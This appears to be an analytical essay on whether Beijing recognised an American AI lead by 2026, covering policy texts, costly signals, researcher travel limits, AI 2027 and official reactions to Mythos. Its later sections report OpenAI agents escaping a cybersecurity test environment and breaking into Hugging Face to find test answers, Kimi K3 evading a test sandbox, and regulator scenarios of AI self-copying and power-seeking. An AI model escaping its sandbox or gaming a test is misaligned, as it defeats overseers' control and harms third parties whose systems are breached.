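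Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went furthest in September 2025. In a speech reproduced in part by Chan, he described AGI as a certainty and as only a starting point. He said AI would move on to superintelligence, which would surpass people and be "capable of iterative self-improvement". Wu had thus publicly accepted the premise behind American fears of a runaway lead.

Wu also had good commercial reason to call AGI a certainty. Alibaba rents out computing power, and he had to justify its promise in early 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. He argued at the time that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AGI would create the largest industry in the world.

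Johnson treats Wu's speech as a sign that the Party-state itself now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. This does not follow, because Alibaba pursues its own interests and the government has punished it before. According to ChinaTalk, Premier Li Keqiang courted the company's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, but regulators later targeted Alibaba in a crackdown on technology companies.

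Given the speeches, officials have probably heard of superintelligence. Li Qiang met Liang in 2025, and in early 2026 he invited Yan Junjie, whose company MiniMax is also trying to build AGI, to a meeting. If authoritative texts don't mention superintelligence, disbelief, caution or a wish to keep plans for it quiet are likelier reasons than ignorance.

### One clause in the Five-Year Plan

The fifteenth Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, gave AI far more prominence than the previous plan did. Writing for DigiChina, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, translates one clause as an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

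Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 plan contained the same Chinese term, so the claim depends on the translation and on the word "consequential". A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* gives a reason to take the new clause more seriously: provincial leaders' promotion usually depends on how they carry out a five-year plan, so the new plan can direct money in a way that the 2017 document could not. The post itself remarks on how short the clause is, at less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

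Specialists still disagreed about what the term meant. In the same DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo took it to mean AGI, while Johanna Costigan took it to mean general-purpose AI. Costigan also noted that the term was missing from the government's 2026 work report, which sets tasks for a single year. She concluded that China's leaders see general AI as a worthwhile aim for researchers over several years but do not want to stake the country's future on it.

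The wording supports her, because an official can satisfy an instruction to "explore" by funding a laboratory. The city of Beijing had also used the phrase in 2023, in measures that included, in Johnson's translation, "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. The drafters of the national plan may simply have picked up a slogan that local officials had used for three years.

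### Does Beijing seek AGI?

Johnson argues that Beijing pursues breakthroughs and applications together, because applications bring the growth and public support that sustain research, while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. A CSET study of Wuhan adds a technical link between the two. The city is putting AI to work in the real world, and CSET argues that this exposure supports "China's march to general AI". On this account, using robots in factories also advances research on general intelligence, so applying AI everywhere would be a route to AGI. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because almost any use of AI would count as evidence for it.

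The national texts give Johnson's argument little support. He relies on five: the 2017 plan, Xi's speeches of 2018 and 2025, an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 and the AI+ document. He quotes 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") from only the first. The ministry used 通用大模型 ("general large models"), which are the models behind ordinary chatbots. He also omits the April 2023 Politburo meeting, which would have been better evidence than any of the five.

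His local examples are stronger. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with backing from the city government and two national ministries. The institute's brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General Artificial Intelligence", World Robot Conference, 2026), describes a national key laboratory that the institute set up with Peking University in 2023. It also presents Tong Tong, a virtual little girl whom the institute introduced in 2024 as the first "general intelligent agent". These researchers want to build machines with the core mental abilities of people, so the Chinese state does fund AGI research in the full sense of the term.

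Zhu's institute prefers brain-inspired designs to the American method of training ever larger language models with ever more compute. This could affect how Beijing judges American progress, because an adviser who thinks language models will never reach general intelligence would tell the leadership that even a much better one was no cause for alarm.

Johnson's opponents include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who argued in a June 2025 paper that there was little evidence of an AGI effort directed from the top and that Western companies benefited from talk of a race. Chan reached a similar conclusion in February 2026 and offered three explanations: many people in China doubt that present methods will lead to AGI soon, Chinese discussions rarely assume that the first country to reach AGI wins everything, and officials treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, whose benefits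 go to whoever uses it best.

Spending figures also support the sceptics. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced one trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years, in front of officials from the main economic ministries. ChinaTalk's believer calls this proof of commitment. The sceptic notes that it comes to $28 billion a year and also covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, whereas Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, was meant to spend $100 billion a year on compute. Alibaba's promised investment comes to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon and Microsoft each spent more than $75 billion in 2024. Alibaba and Tencent invested $341 million in Zhipu, compared with Microsoft's $14 billion investment in OpenAI.

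These comparisons don't show whether China doubts that AGI is near or lacks the means to pursue it, because American export controls limit how many advanced chips a Chinese company can buy. The believer in ChinaTalk's dialogue says that China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. The sceptic makes the most persuasive point in the exchange, replying that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among many small data centres that were often partly idle. A government that expected AGI soon could have concentrated them. In February 2026 Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres to pool their chips.

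Chan also mentions that Beijing had been slow to let in Nvidia's H200 chips and that it encouraged Chinese companies to give their best models away. Both facts are consistent with China not racing, but other explanations fit almost as well. A government preparing for a long contest might refuse to depend on American chips, and a company that is behind can use free models to win customers.

China's rules for AI are similarly ambiguous. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to release it to the public, which suggests the state was not in a hurry. Yet prominent Chinese thinkers have warned that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, and ChinaTalk's believer argues that nobody would worry about this without taking AGI seriously. According to The Wire China, leading Chinese AI experts launched a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes in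 February 2025, with government support. Its framework called for cooperation against "substantial AI risks", which could include much more ordinary dangers than superintelligence.

China could have a secret AGI programme. Chan argues that a government hiding one would have stopped its companies from talking about AGI, but their talk might equally serve as cover. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he could not see into the defence sector, and a secret project would not appear in the military journals covered by the RAND study either. A large Chinese project would be about as hard to hide as an American one, for the same reasons.

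The public evidence up to March 2026 therefore supports the sceptics' view of the state's priorities. Beijing put most of its effort into applying AI, paid for AGI research as a long-term bet, and let private companies pursue AGI in earnest. The leaders may have thought AGI possible but believed that China could safely come second. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026 that once somebody has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they had with electric cars. The comparison fails if American AI begins to speed up its own development.

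## Which signals would show that Beijing has recognised a lead

Much of the evidence up to early 2026 fits a Chinese government that expects AGI and one that doesn't about equally well. Better evidence would be something Chinese leaders would be unlikely to say or do unless they had reached a particular level of recognition.

### How to rank Chinese texts

A Chinese text matters more the more officials have to act on it. From the most to the least authoritative, the usual kinds are:

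1. Xi Jinping's speeches, decisions of the Central Committee and official reports of Politburo meetings, which set the direction for Party, state and military.
2. The Five-Year Plan and the State Council's plans and regulations, which give ministries and provinces work to do.
3. Documents from a single ministry or province, which may carry money and deadlines but apply only to one field or region.
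4. Unsigned commentaries in Party newspapers, which explain official policy.
5. Signed articles and speeches by scholars, officers and business leaders, which show what editors and censors will tolerate.

Only the first three are authoritative texts. A speech by Xi is not a law, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* relays Matt Sheehan's point that it gives everyone below Xi "something to cite". An official seeking money for a laboratory can quote the speech in the application, and a rival has to oppose the project without contradicting the speech.

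In a January 2025 PLA Daily article on AGI, two professors advised China to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". Advice in a signed article binds nobody. If the same advice appeared in an order from the Central Military Commission, staff officers would have to write plans and hold exercises. If Xi gave it to the Politburo, then the intelligence services, economic planners and big technology companies would all have to work out what it required of them. Foreign analysts could then reasonably conclude that China's leaders saw American AGI as a military threat.

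Officials choose the words of important speeches very carefully (Sheehan, *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, 2026), so a change between two texts of the same rank can be informative. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reports such a change in July 2026, when Xi's tone on AI moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". This is evidence of growing worry about AI, but it doesn't indicate whether Xi thinks the United States is ahead.

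### Why actions count for more than words

Leaders can praise AI to please investors, warn about it to impress foreign diplomats, or keep quiet about it to hide a plan, all with little sacrifice. A costly signal is an action that a government would be unlikely to take unless it believed what the action implies.

If the Chinese government ordered its largest technology companies to hand half of their AI chips to one laboratory, that would be much better evidence that its leaders expect superintelligence than a speech calling AI decisive for the nation's future, because few other motives would lead to such an order. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 10 per cent estimate that the leaders expect superintelligence. If leaders who expected it would give the speech 80 per cent of the time, and leaders who didn't would give it 50 per cent of the time, the speech should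 raise the estimate to only about 15 per cent. If leaders who expected it would order the chip transfer 60 per cent of the time, and leaders who didn't would order it 5 per cent of the time, the order should raise the estimate from 10 per cent to about 57 per cent.

In a podcast episode summarised in StationLM's *Your Undivided Attention*, the speakers argue that a state planning a Manhattan Project for AI would not tell local officials to spend scarce chips on deploying AI. This is a good argument that no crash programme is under way now. It is weaker evidence that the government doubts that AGI is coming, because a government might expect AGI in fifteen years and see no hurry.

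### Nine signals

The table's third column gives the highest level of recognition each signal would normally show: that AI matters, that the United States leads in some capability, or that the lead could end in superintelligence.

| Signal | What it would look like | Level of recognition | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording in authoritative texts | A Party plan or a speech by Xi mentions self-improving AI or a rival's decisive lead | Superintelligence, if the words are clear | The Chinese term for AGI has two meanings, and leaders may keep quiet on purpose |
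| Leadership meetings | The Politburo holds an unscheduled session soon after an American advance | American lead | Most meetings on AI concern growth, jobs or diplomacy |
| Dedicated budget or project | A national programme has a chief, its own money and a target for what its AI must be able to do | Superintelligence, if that is the target | Ministries relabel old programmes, and outsiders may overlook a project that uses unfamiliar methods |
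| Pooling of compute | The state moves companies' chips to one site or one laboratory | American lead, possibly superintelligence | The state may only want to stop local governments from wasting chips |
| Secrecy and travel limits | Researchers need permission to go abroad, stop publishing or move to closed sites | AI matters; more if whole teams disappear from view | Governments also guard trade secrets and try to prevent emigration |
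| End to open release | Companies stop publishing their best models on government orders | American lead | Companies may want to charge for their models, and officials may fear hackers |
| Military tasking | The Central Military Commission orders units to prepare for an enemy with AGI | American lead, possibly superintelligence | Ordinary work on drones and targeting produces similar contracts |
| Intelligence priorities | Spies turn from chip designs to how fast American laboratories' own research is going | American lead, possibly superintelligence | The public hears mainly of failed operations, and companies steal for profit |
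| Censorship patterns | Censors block foreign forecasts of AGI, and newspapers all take one line | AI matters, possibly superintelligence | Censors may object to criticism of the Party and not care about the AI |

Xi's first in-person appearance at the World AI Conference, in Shanghai in July 2026, is a typical leadership signal. Sheehan calls it significant, and it does show that AI matters to Xi. But it doesn't show that he has recognised an American lead, because a leader who wanted to sell Chinese AI abroad would have had just as much reason to go.

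A dedicated project can escape analysts' notice if it doesn't resemble an American one, with giant clusters training language models. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project involving Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that tries to reach AGI through systems that interact with the real world. According to CSET, the project attracted no attention outside China, although it could be far more important than DeepSeek's early work.

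If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing their models openly, the change would be easy to see but hard to interpret. At the Shanghai conference, the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), while press reports said Beijing was considering export limits on advanced models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which such pressure begins after the Chinese company Z.ai publishes a model that is good at hacking. The alarmed government starts to check every later model's cyber capabilities before release. An outsider who saw China closing its models might conclude that Beijing had recognised an American lead, when the government was in fact reacting to a Chinese model.

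### Travel limits on AI researchers

China has long controlled foreign travel by people with sensitive knowledge, including university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned companies (Jeong, 2026, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*). In 2026 the government extended the practice to private AI companies. According to Bloomberg, leading specialists at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to go abroad since early in the year.

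On 28 September Bloomberg reported that officials had begun explaining wider travel limits to founders of well-known start-ups and heads of companies in strategic fields. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission for even a short trip. This requirement is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone whose own travel is restricted. Bloomberg's sources expect the list of restricted people to grow.

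Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, did much to prompt these measures. White's *Eight Days in China* reports that by the time Beijing forced Meta to undo the purchase, Manus engineers had already joined Meta's AI team and the investors had received their money. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on trade controls, notes that in March the authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China. White adds that on 24 April the National Development and Reform Commission privately told several leading AI companies to refuse American investment unless they had authorisation.

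The government then strengthened the legal basis for exit bans. On 31 July, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced that Premier Li Qiang had signed a State Council regulation on travel into and out of China. It took effect on 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in ways that may endanger "national industrial security or technological security". Other bans in the same article last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. Under Article 6, officials need not tell people about a ban if doing so could affect national security, so a researcher might first learn of one at the airport.

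The regulation is a high-ranking text but weak evidence of recognition. Article 4 doesn't mention AI, and Xinhua's announcement didn't mention technology. Asia Times (2026) describes two aims, to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how and to discourage tourists from visiting "high-risk" countries such as Japan. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation creates no general requirement to get approval before going abroad. The approvals that Bloomberg describes therefore presumably rest on other, unpublished instructions. Those instructions are the better signal because they single out AI and chip specialists.

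Travel restrictions also carry risks for China. When researchers can't travel, China loses one of its better sources on American laboratories' unpublished ideas. According to Bloomberg, the policy may also force specialists with global ambitions to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. A government that accepts these risks must think that its researchers know something worth protecting, which shows confidence in Chinese AI at least as much as fear of American AI. If Beijing thought it was hopelessly behind, it would see fewer secrets to protect and more to gain from sending researchers abroad.

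The limits are good evidence that Beijing considers AI a strategic technology, which is the first level of recognition, but outsiders can learn little from them about the other two levels. The same controls cover chip executives and staff of state-owned companies, so the comparison with nuclear scientists is less ominous than it sounds. It would be more revealing if leading researchers stopped publishing and moved to a guarded site.

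### What AI 2027 predicted for mid-2026

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, includes such a site. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", contains predictions specific enough to check.

| Subject | Prediction for mid-2026 | How outsiders could check it |
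|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The General Secretary commits fully to a big AI push that he had tried to avoid | Speeches, Party decisions and budgets |
| Model gap | DeepCent is about six months behind the best OpenBrain models | Tests of released models |
| Chips | China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its own chips are about three years behind | Industry estimates |
| Organisation | China begins to nationalise AI research; companies share information at once, and the best researchers merge into one group within a year | Changes of ownership and staff |
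| Site | A development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant houses a huge data centre, with secure homes and offices for researchers | Satellite images |
| Pooling | Almost half of China's AI compute works for the group, and over 80 per cent of new chips go to the zone | Chip sales and shortages at other companies |
| Espionage | Intelligence agencies prepare to steal OpenBrain's model and debate when to do it | Very little until somebody detects a theft |
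| Taiwan | Some Party members discuss a blockade or an invasion | Almost nothing, unless somebody leaks |

These items should not count equally as evidence that Beijing has recognised a lead. The model gap and the shortage of chips describe China's position before that recognition, so they could come true even if the government did nothing. The new organisation, the site and the pooling of chips would be expensive, visible and hard to explain unless the government believed AGI was coming. In the summary of *AI 2027*, the site has millions of chips and 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, about as much as one top American laboratory. That many chips beside a nuclear power plant would be hard to hide.

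AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part extends trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. There is no such trend for predicting when a General Secretary will change his mind. In the scenario, he changes course in 2026 because hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, but the paper does not explain why he listens to them then rather than a year earlier or later.

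If China has not woken up by July 2026, that would not refute the prediction. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the measurable items at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If China's reaction depends on how good AI has become, and that pace had continued, the fifteen months from April 2025 to July 2026 would become about twenty-three, and China would wake up around March 2027. However, AI has advanced very fast since that grading, so slow progress would be a weaker explanation for a long delay.

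### What Chinese media left out of AI 2027

Researchers searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs for reactions to the scenario, and this served as a small test of Chinese censorship. They analysed nine items, almost all from the first few days after the scenario's publication.

The most prominent was an article that appeared less than a day after the scenario, first on WeChat and then on Sina Finance and The Paper, two widely read news sites. It described the coming of AGI and superintelligence in detail but left China out of the timeline. Its list of milestones skipped from early to late 2026, omitting "China Wakes Up", and then to March 2027, omitting the theft of OpenBrain's model by Chinese spies the month before.

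Other items had similar gaps. A user on the video site Bilibili posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, leaving out the later parts on the race with China and on AI that turns against its makers. A blogger on Tencent News kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026 but joked that "we" had woken up ahead of schedule.

Less prominent writers wrote more freely. One retold the plot, including the theft and Taiwan, but labelled it science fiction, and had 24 readers two weeks later. Another discussed Chinese espionage, thinly disguising China as "East Big", on a blog that may be hosted abroad. A discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, with more than 155,000 views, covered chip controls and the difficulty of controlling AI. Many contributors complained that the scenario was biased against China.

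The scenario describes a coup against the Party, yet its website remained accessible in China. The researchers suggested that this might mean AGI had not yet become a national security priority. If it did, they would expect censors to block foreign forecasts more consistently, allow less variety in domestic discussion and promote an official account of China's AI ambitions.

This is a clever idea, but the evidence for it is thin. Chinese censors worry most about material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and many of these posts had very few viewers. Officials, editors or cautious authors could have made the cuts. Writers in China have good reason to leave out coups and spies whatever they or the government think of AGI, and the articles that cut references to China kept the material on superintelligence. A government that took AGI seriously might also want its engineers to read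 foreign forecasts. The nine items are most useful as a baseline for comparison with Chinese coverage of later forecasts such as *AI 2040*.

### Would an American state project wake China up?

In late 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reported on conversations he had during two weeks in China. He asked what might make China take AGI seriously, and most people had no answer. One suggestion was that a prominent AI project run by the American government would do so fastest, especially one that openly aimed at American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for an American "Manhattan Project" could easily backfire, and that if the United States wanted to keep its lead, it would do better to stay quiet or to combine the project with much stricter export controls.

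His hypothesis is plausible because Beijing has to interpret American signals too. When the head of an American company promises superintelligence, a Chinese official can attribute the promise to the need to raise money. A president who spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a national project and put the military in charge would be harder to dismiss, because the signal would be costly and would come from the kind of institution that Chinese officials are used to watching.

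Todd's report is weak evidence, though. It rests on a single suggestion about how the Chinese government would behave in a situation that had never arisen, made by people who were willing to discuss AGI with a visiting foreigner. Anyone in China who disliked the idea of an American crash programme also had a reason to tell him that it would backfire. The conversations took place before DeepSeek's success in January 2025, which changed how many Chinese investors and officials thought about AI.

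Impressions like these also change as people repeat them. The physicist Steve Hsu returned from China in 2024 and reported "quiet confidence" there that no foreign country could stop China's rise. In *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, a commenter complains that the essayist Gwern misreported Hsu's account.

AlphaGo is a partial counterexample to Todd's hypothesis. It was a private company's Go program with no American state project behind it, yet it helped persuade Beijing that AI mattered and that the West was ahead. A striking demonstration may therefore be enough for the first two levels of recognition. Todd's trigger would matter most for the third, because a government that announced a race to superintelligence would be telling Beijing directly that it thought its lead could end in superintelligence.

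## What Beijing said and did as American models advanced in 2026

American AI developments in 2026 included a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release and a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Chinese officials' statements grew more specific during the year, and in September the minister of state security named two American models as dangers to China. Some of the statements, though, repeated warnings that a Chinese regulator had been giving since 2024.

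### The regulator's warnings of 2024 and 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China worried about runaway AI well before Mythos. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first explicit scenario appeared in an AI safety framework of September 2024. The framework did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with people for control.

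An expanded version followed in September 2025. Its new scenario begins with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in the AI's intelligence, after which the AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. The drafters also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary later published on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to protect human survival and development.

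The leap resembles what American researchers call an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in ability that could follow from recursive self-improvement. So Chinese officials had the idea at least six months before Anthropic announced Mythos. But the framework is guidance, not law, and it describes a danger to humanity as a whole. An official who feared an American lead would also want to know whose AI was likely to leap first and what its owners would do next.

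The frameworks make later statements harder to interpret. A Chinese official who warned of loss of control in 2026 might have been responding to American events or repeating a position the regulator had adopted two years earlier.

### Superintelligence in People's Daily

On 9 January People's Daily (2026) printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"), a conversation between Peng Fei, one of its commentators, and Zeng Yi, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The headline's term for superintelligence, 超级人工智能, is much less ambiguous than the Chinese term for AGI.

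A standard way to make models behave well is to have people rate their answers, then train the models to give the kind of answer people prefer. Zeng doubted that this would work on a superintelligence, which might be aware of itself. He hoped that such a system could develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, so that its good behaviour would not depend on outside rules.

Peng said that some developed countries had the accelerator "floored". Zeng replied, in the version People's Daily printed, that creating the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everybody would. He wanted an international body that could enforce its decisions, and he thought the countries with the most advanced technology had the greatest duty to hold back until there were rules. He would rather slow down a little than rush humanity into a disaster it could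 not recover from.

Peng presumably had the United States in mind, and Zeng accepted that one country might build superintelligence on its own. This is very close to recognising that the American lead could end in superintelligence. But the two men worried more about what a superintelligence might do to humanity than about what its owner might do to China.

The conversation does not bind any official. When China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, ran excerpts in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), the editors added that the views were not necessarily their own. Zeng also says such things often. In July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them to extinction had always existed, according to the news site Guancha (2026). His repeating this opinion is weak evidence that the government has changed its mind.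 But the conversation does show that by January the Party's main newspaper was willing to discuss superintelligence as a real prospect and to complain that other countries were rushing towards it.

### Mythos and the rules for agents

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. Ten days later, leading Chinese and Western scientists met at the Royal Society in London to discuss attacks that use AI. They included Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Zhang's institute (2026) reported that they signed a statement warning that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could within a year acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use.

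The scientists were worried that a dangerous ability would spread, which is a different concern from an American lead. If ordinary criminals get hacking tools as good as a state's within a year, the country that built them first has only a brief advantage, and every government has a reason to cooperate against the criminals.

In May the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents. According to AsiaOne, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned training data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. They also leave the final decision on an agent's autonomous choices to the user. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed placing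 independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates.

These guidelines are stronger evidence than a newspaper dialogue because they give companies work to do. They show that the regulator took agents seriously, but they are poor evidence of anything more. Any country whose companies were selling agents would need similar rules, whether or not an American company had just built a model that was better at hacking.

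Officials said little in public about Mythos itself during these months. On 4 August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan 2026, The Next Web) reported that officials privately feared that the model, which they could not get, might become an offensive cyber weapon. Stan contrasts this anxiety with China's year-long effort to sell the world cheap, open AI. Admitting that the most alarming model was American and closed would have undermined that effort, so officials' public silence is a poor guide to what they thought. Reports of private fears are hard to check, but this one became much more credible within six weeks, when the minister of state security expressed the same fear in print.

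### Xi's speech in July

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping asked the audience four questions, starting with "When machines begin to think, how should humans coexist with them?" The others concerned security when algorithms take part in decisions, the pace of regulation, and the gap between rich and poor countries (Chen and Gu 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*).

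*构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), by Yang Zekun of Renmin University, quotes the speech at more length. Xi wanted AI to be a "trusted tool" for humanity. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system to ensure that AI always stays under human control. He also asked other countries to join China in opposing those that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above everyone else's. He didn't name the United States, but it justifies its export controls on national security grounds.

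The regulator's concern about losing control of AI reached a speech by Xi, the highest-ranking kind of Chinese text, 22 months after it appeared in a guidance document. The wording in the speech was vaguer. The 2024 framework described an AI that copies itself and seeks power, whereas "human control" could also mean stopping a chatbot from repeating forbidden political opinions.

Xi had compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and the first official interpretations of this were mild. Two days later, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, warned of biased algorithms, misuse of personal data, and feeds that show people only what they already like, none of which requires AI to be especially intelligent.

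### The break-in at Hugging Face

The tone on the same website changed within five days. In mid-July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 24 July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Should Take the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?") that what people had long feared had finally happened.

Zhong explains that OpenAI's researchers had loosened the models' safety limits to test how well they could attack, but had not given them direct access to the internet. The models used a security flaw to get out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compares them to a candidate who climbs out of the examination hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to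 make paper clips, and which uses up the Earth to make them without any ill will towards people. Zhong concludes that checking everything an AI says cannot make it safe, because a capable agent can combine hundreds of harmless-looking steps into something its designers never imagined.

On the website of the Party's leading journal, Zhong makes the standard Western argument about loss of control and calls the danger increasingly accepted as real. But Zhong blames the United States for leaving safety to the market. Zhong also mentions that one of the two models was stronger than anything OpenAI had released, but doesn't say that American companies were in the lead or discuss how far ahead they might be.

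Chinese models behaved similarly. In August, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AsiaOne. The incident was evidence against any claim by Chinese officials that loss of control was only an American failing.

### The minister of state security names Mythos

On 13 September Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, published an article on AI in the Cyberspace Administration's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen described Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now quickly find large numbers of software flaws, link them into an attack path and carry out complex break-ins, and that this put China's critical infrastructure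 at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China.

This is the clearest recognition of an American lead in the 2026 record. Its author commands the foreign intelligence service and can turn his own advice into instructions, though a signed article is not itself an order. He also had time to think, since the article came out 159 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and his staff had presumably studied the model for much of that time.

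Some of what he wrote has more ordinary explanations. A security minister gains money and influence when his colleagues feel threatened, and his complaints about "closed-source ecosystems" and foreign export controls support China's promotion of open models. He didn't need secret information either. Martin notes that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, had issued a similar warning in June. Some Chinese hackers also knew from experience what American models could do. Days before the article appeared, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

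The minister listed six risks from AI. He put the danger to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" first, ahead of hacking, because hostile groups could use AI to produce rumours and propaganda cheaply and in bulk. He also listed spying and data leaks, American technology controls, the use of algorithms to govern society, and military operations. Halter (2026) concludes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* that the Party worries most about how AI might affect its hold on politics.

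The article does not mention human extinction, as a columnist points out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The dangers the minister describes come mostly from people using AI against China or the Party, while the regulator's scenarios concern what AI might do by itself. A day after his article, the Cyberspace Administration published a new version of its framework, which Martin says focuses on agents and robots and treats "loss of control" as a core risk. Both earlier versions also came out in September, which suggests an annual routine.

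Neither concern is a fear of American superintelligence. The minister treated Mythos as a better weapon, not as a step towards AI that designs its own successors.

### Amodei's essay and the reply

The minister's article came a day after an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei argued for a worldwide slowdown in AI development and predicted that without one, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. He accepted that a slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger, and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

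Chinese readers already knew that some of Amodei's staff were frightened of AI, and censors evidently allowed the coverage. On 10 September, state media carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade, as translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

The foreign ministry replied to Amodei on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told a press conference that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. This was the government's official position, but it was also a diplomat's reply to a hostile essay, ten days before a planned meeting between Xi and President Trump. Guo addressed Amodei's motives but not his forecast. Beijing was willing to call AI dangerous but would not accept an American solution. *Beijing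 issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) discusses the minister's article and the refusal together.

Global Times was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. This was a reasonable reading, since Reuters reported that Amodei thought democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how the two countries could cooperate if the United States wanted China's help with safety while denying it the chips for advanced AI.

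On 13 September Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which provided a more direct test of what Chinese commentators thought. If Chinese experts shared this belief, they had reason to be alarmed that an American president was acting on it. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), published in Global Times the next day, collected their responses. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, called the focus on containing China narrow and warned that a winner-takes-all approach would make common rules harder to agree. He added that governance should not be used to lock in one country's advantages. The technology analyst Ma Jihua was confident that the United States could not hold back China's progress. The article argues that victory would not protect the winner from the risks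 of AI and describes the American lead as narrowing.

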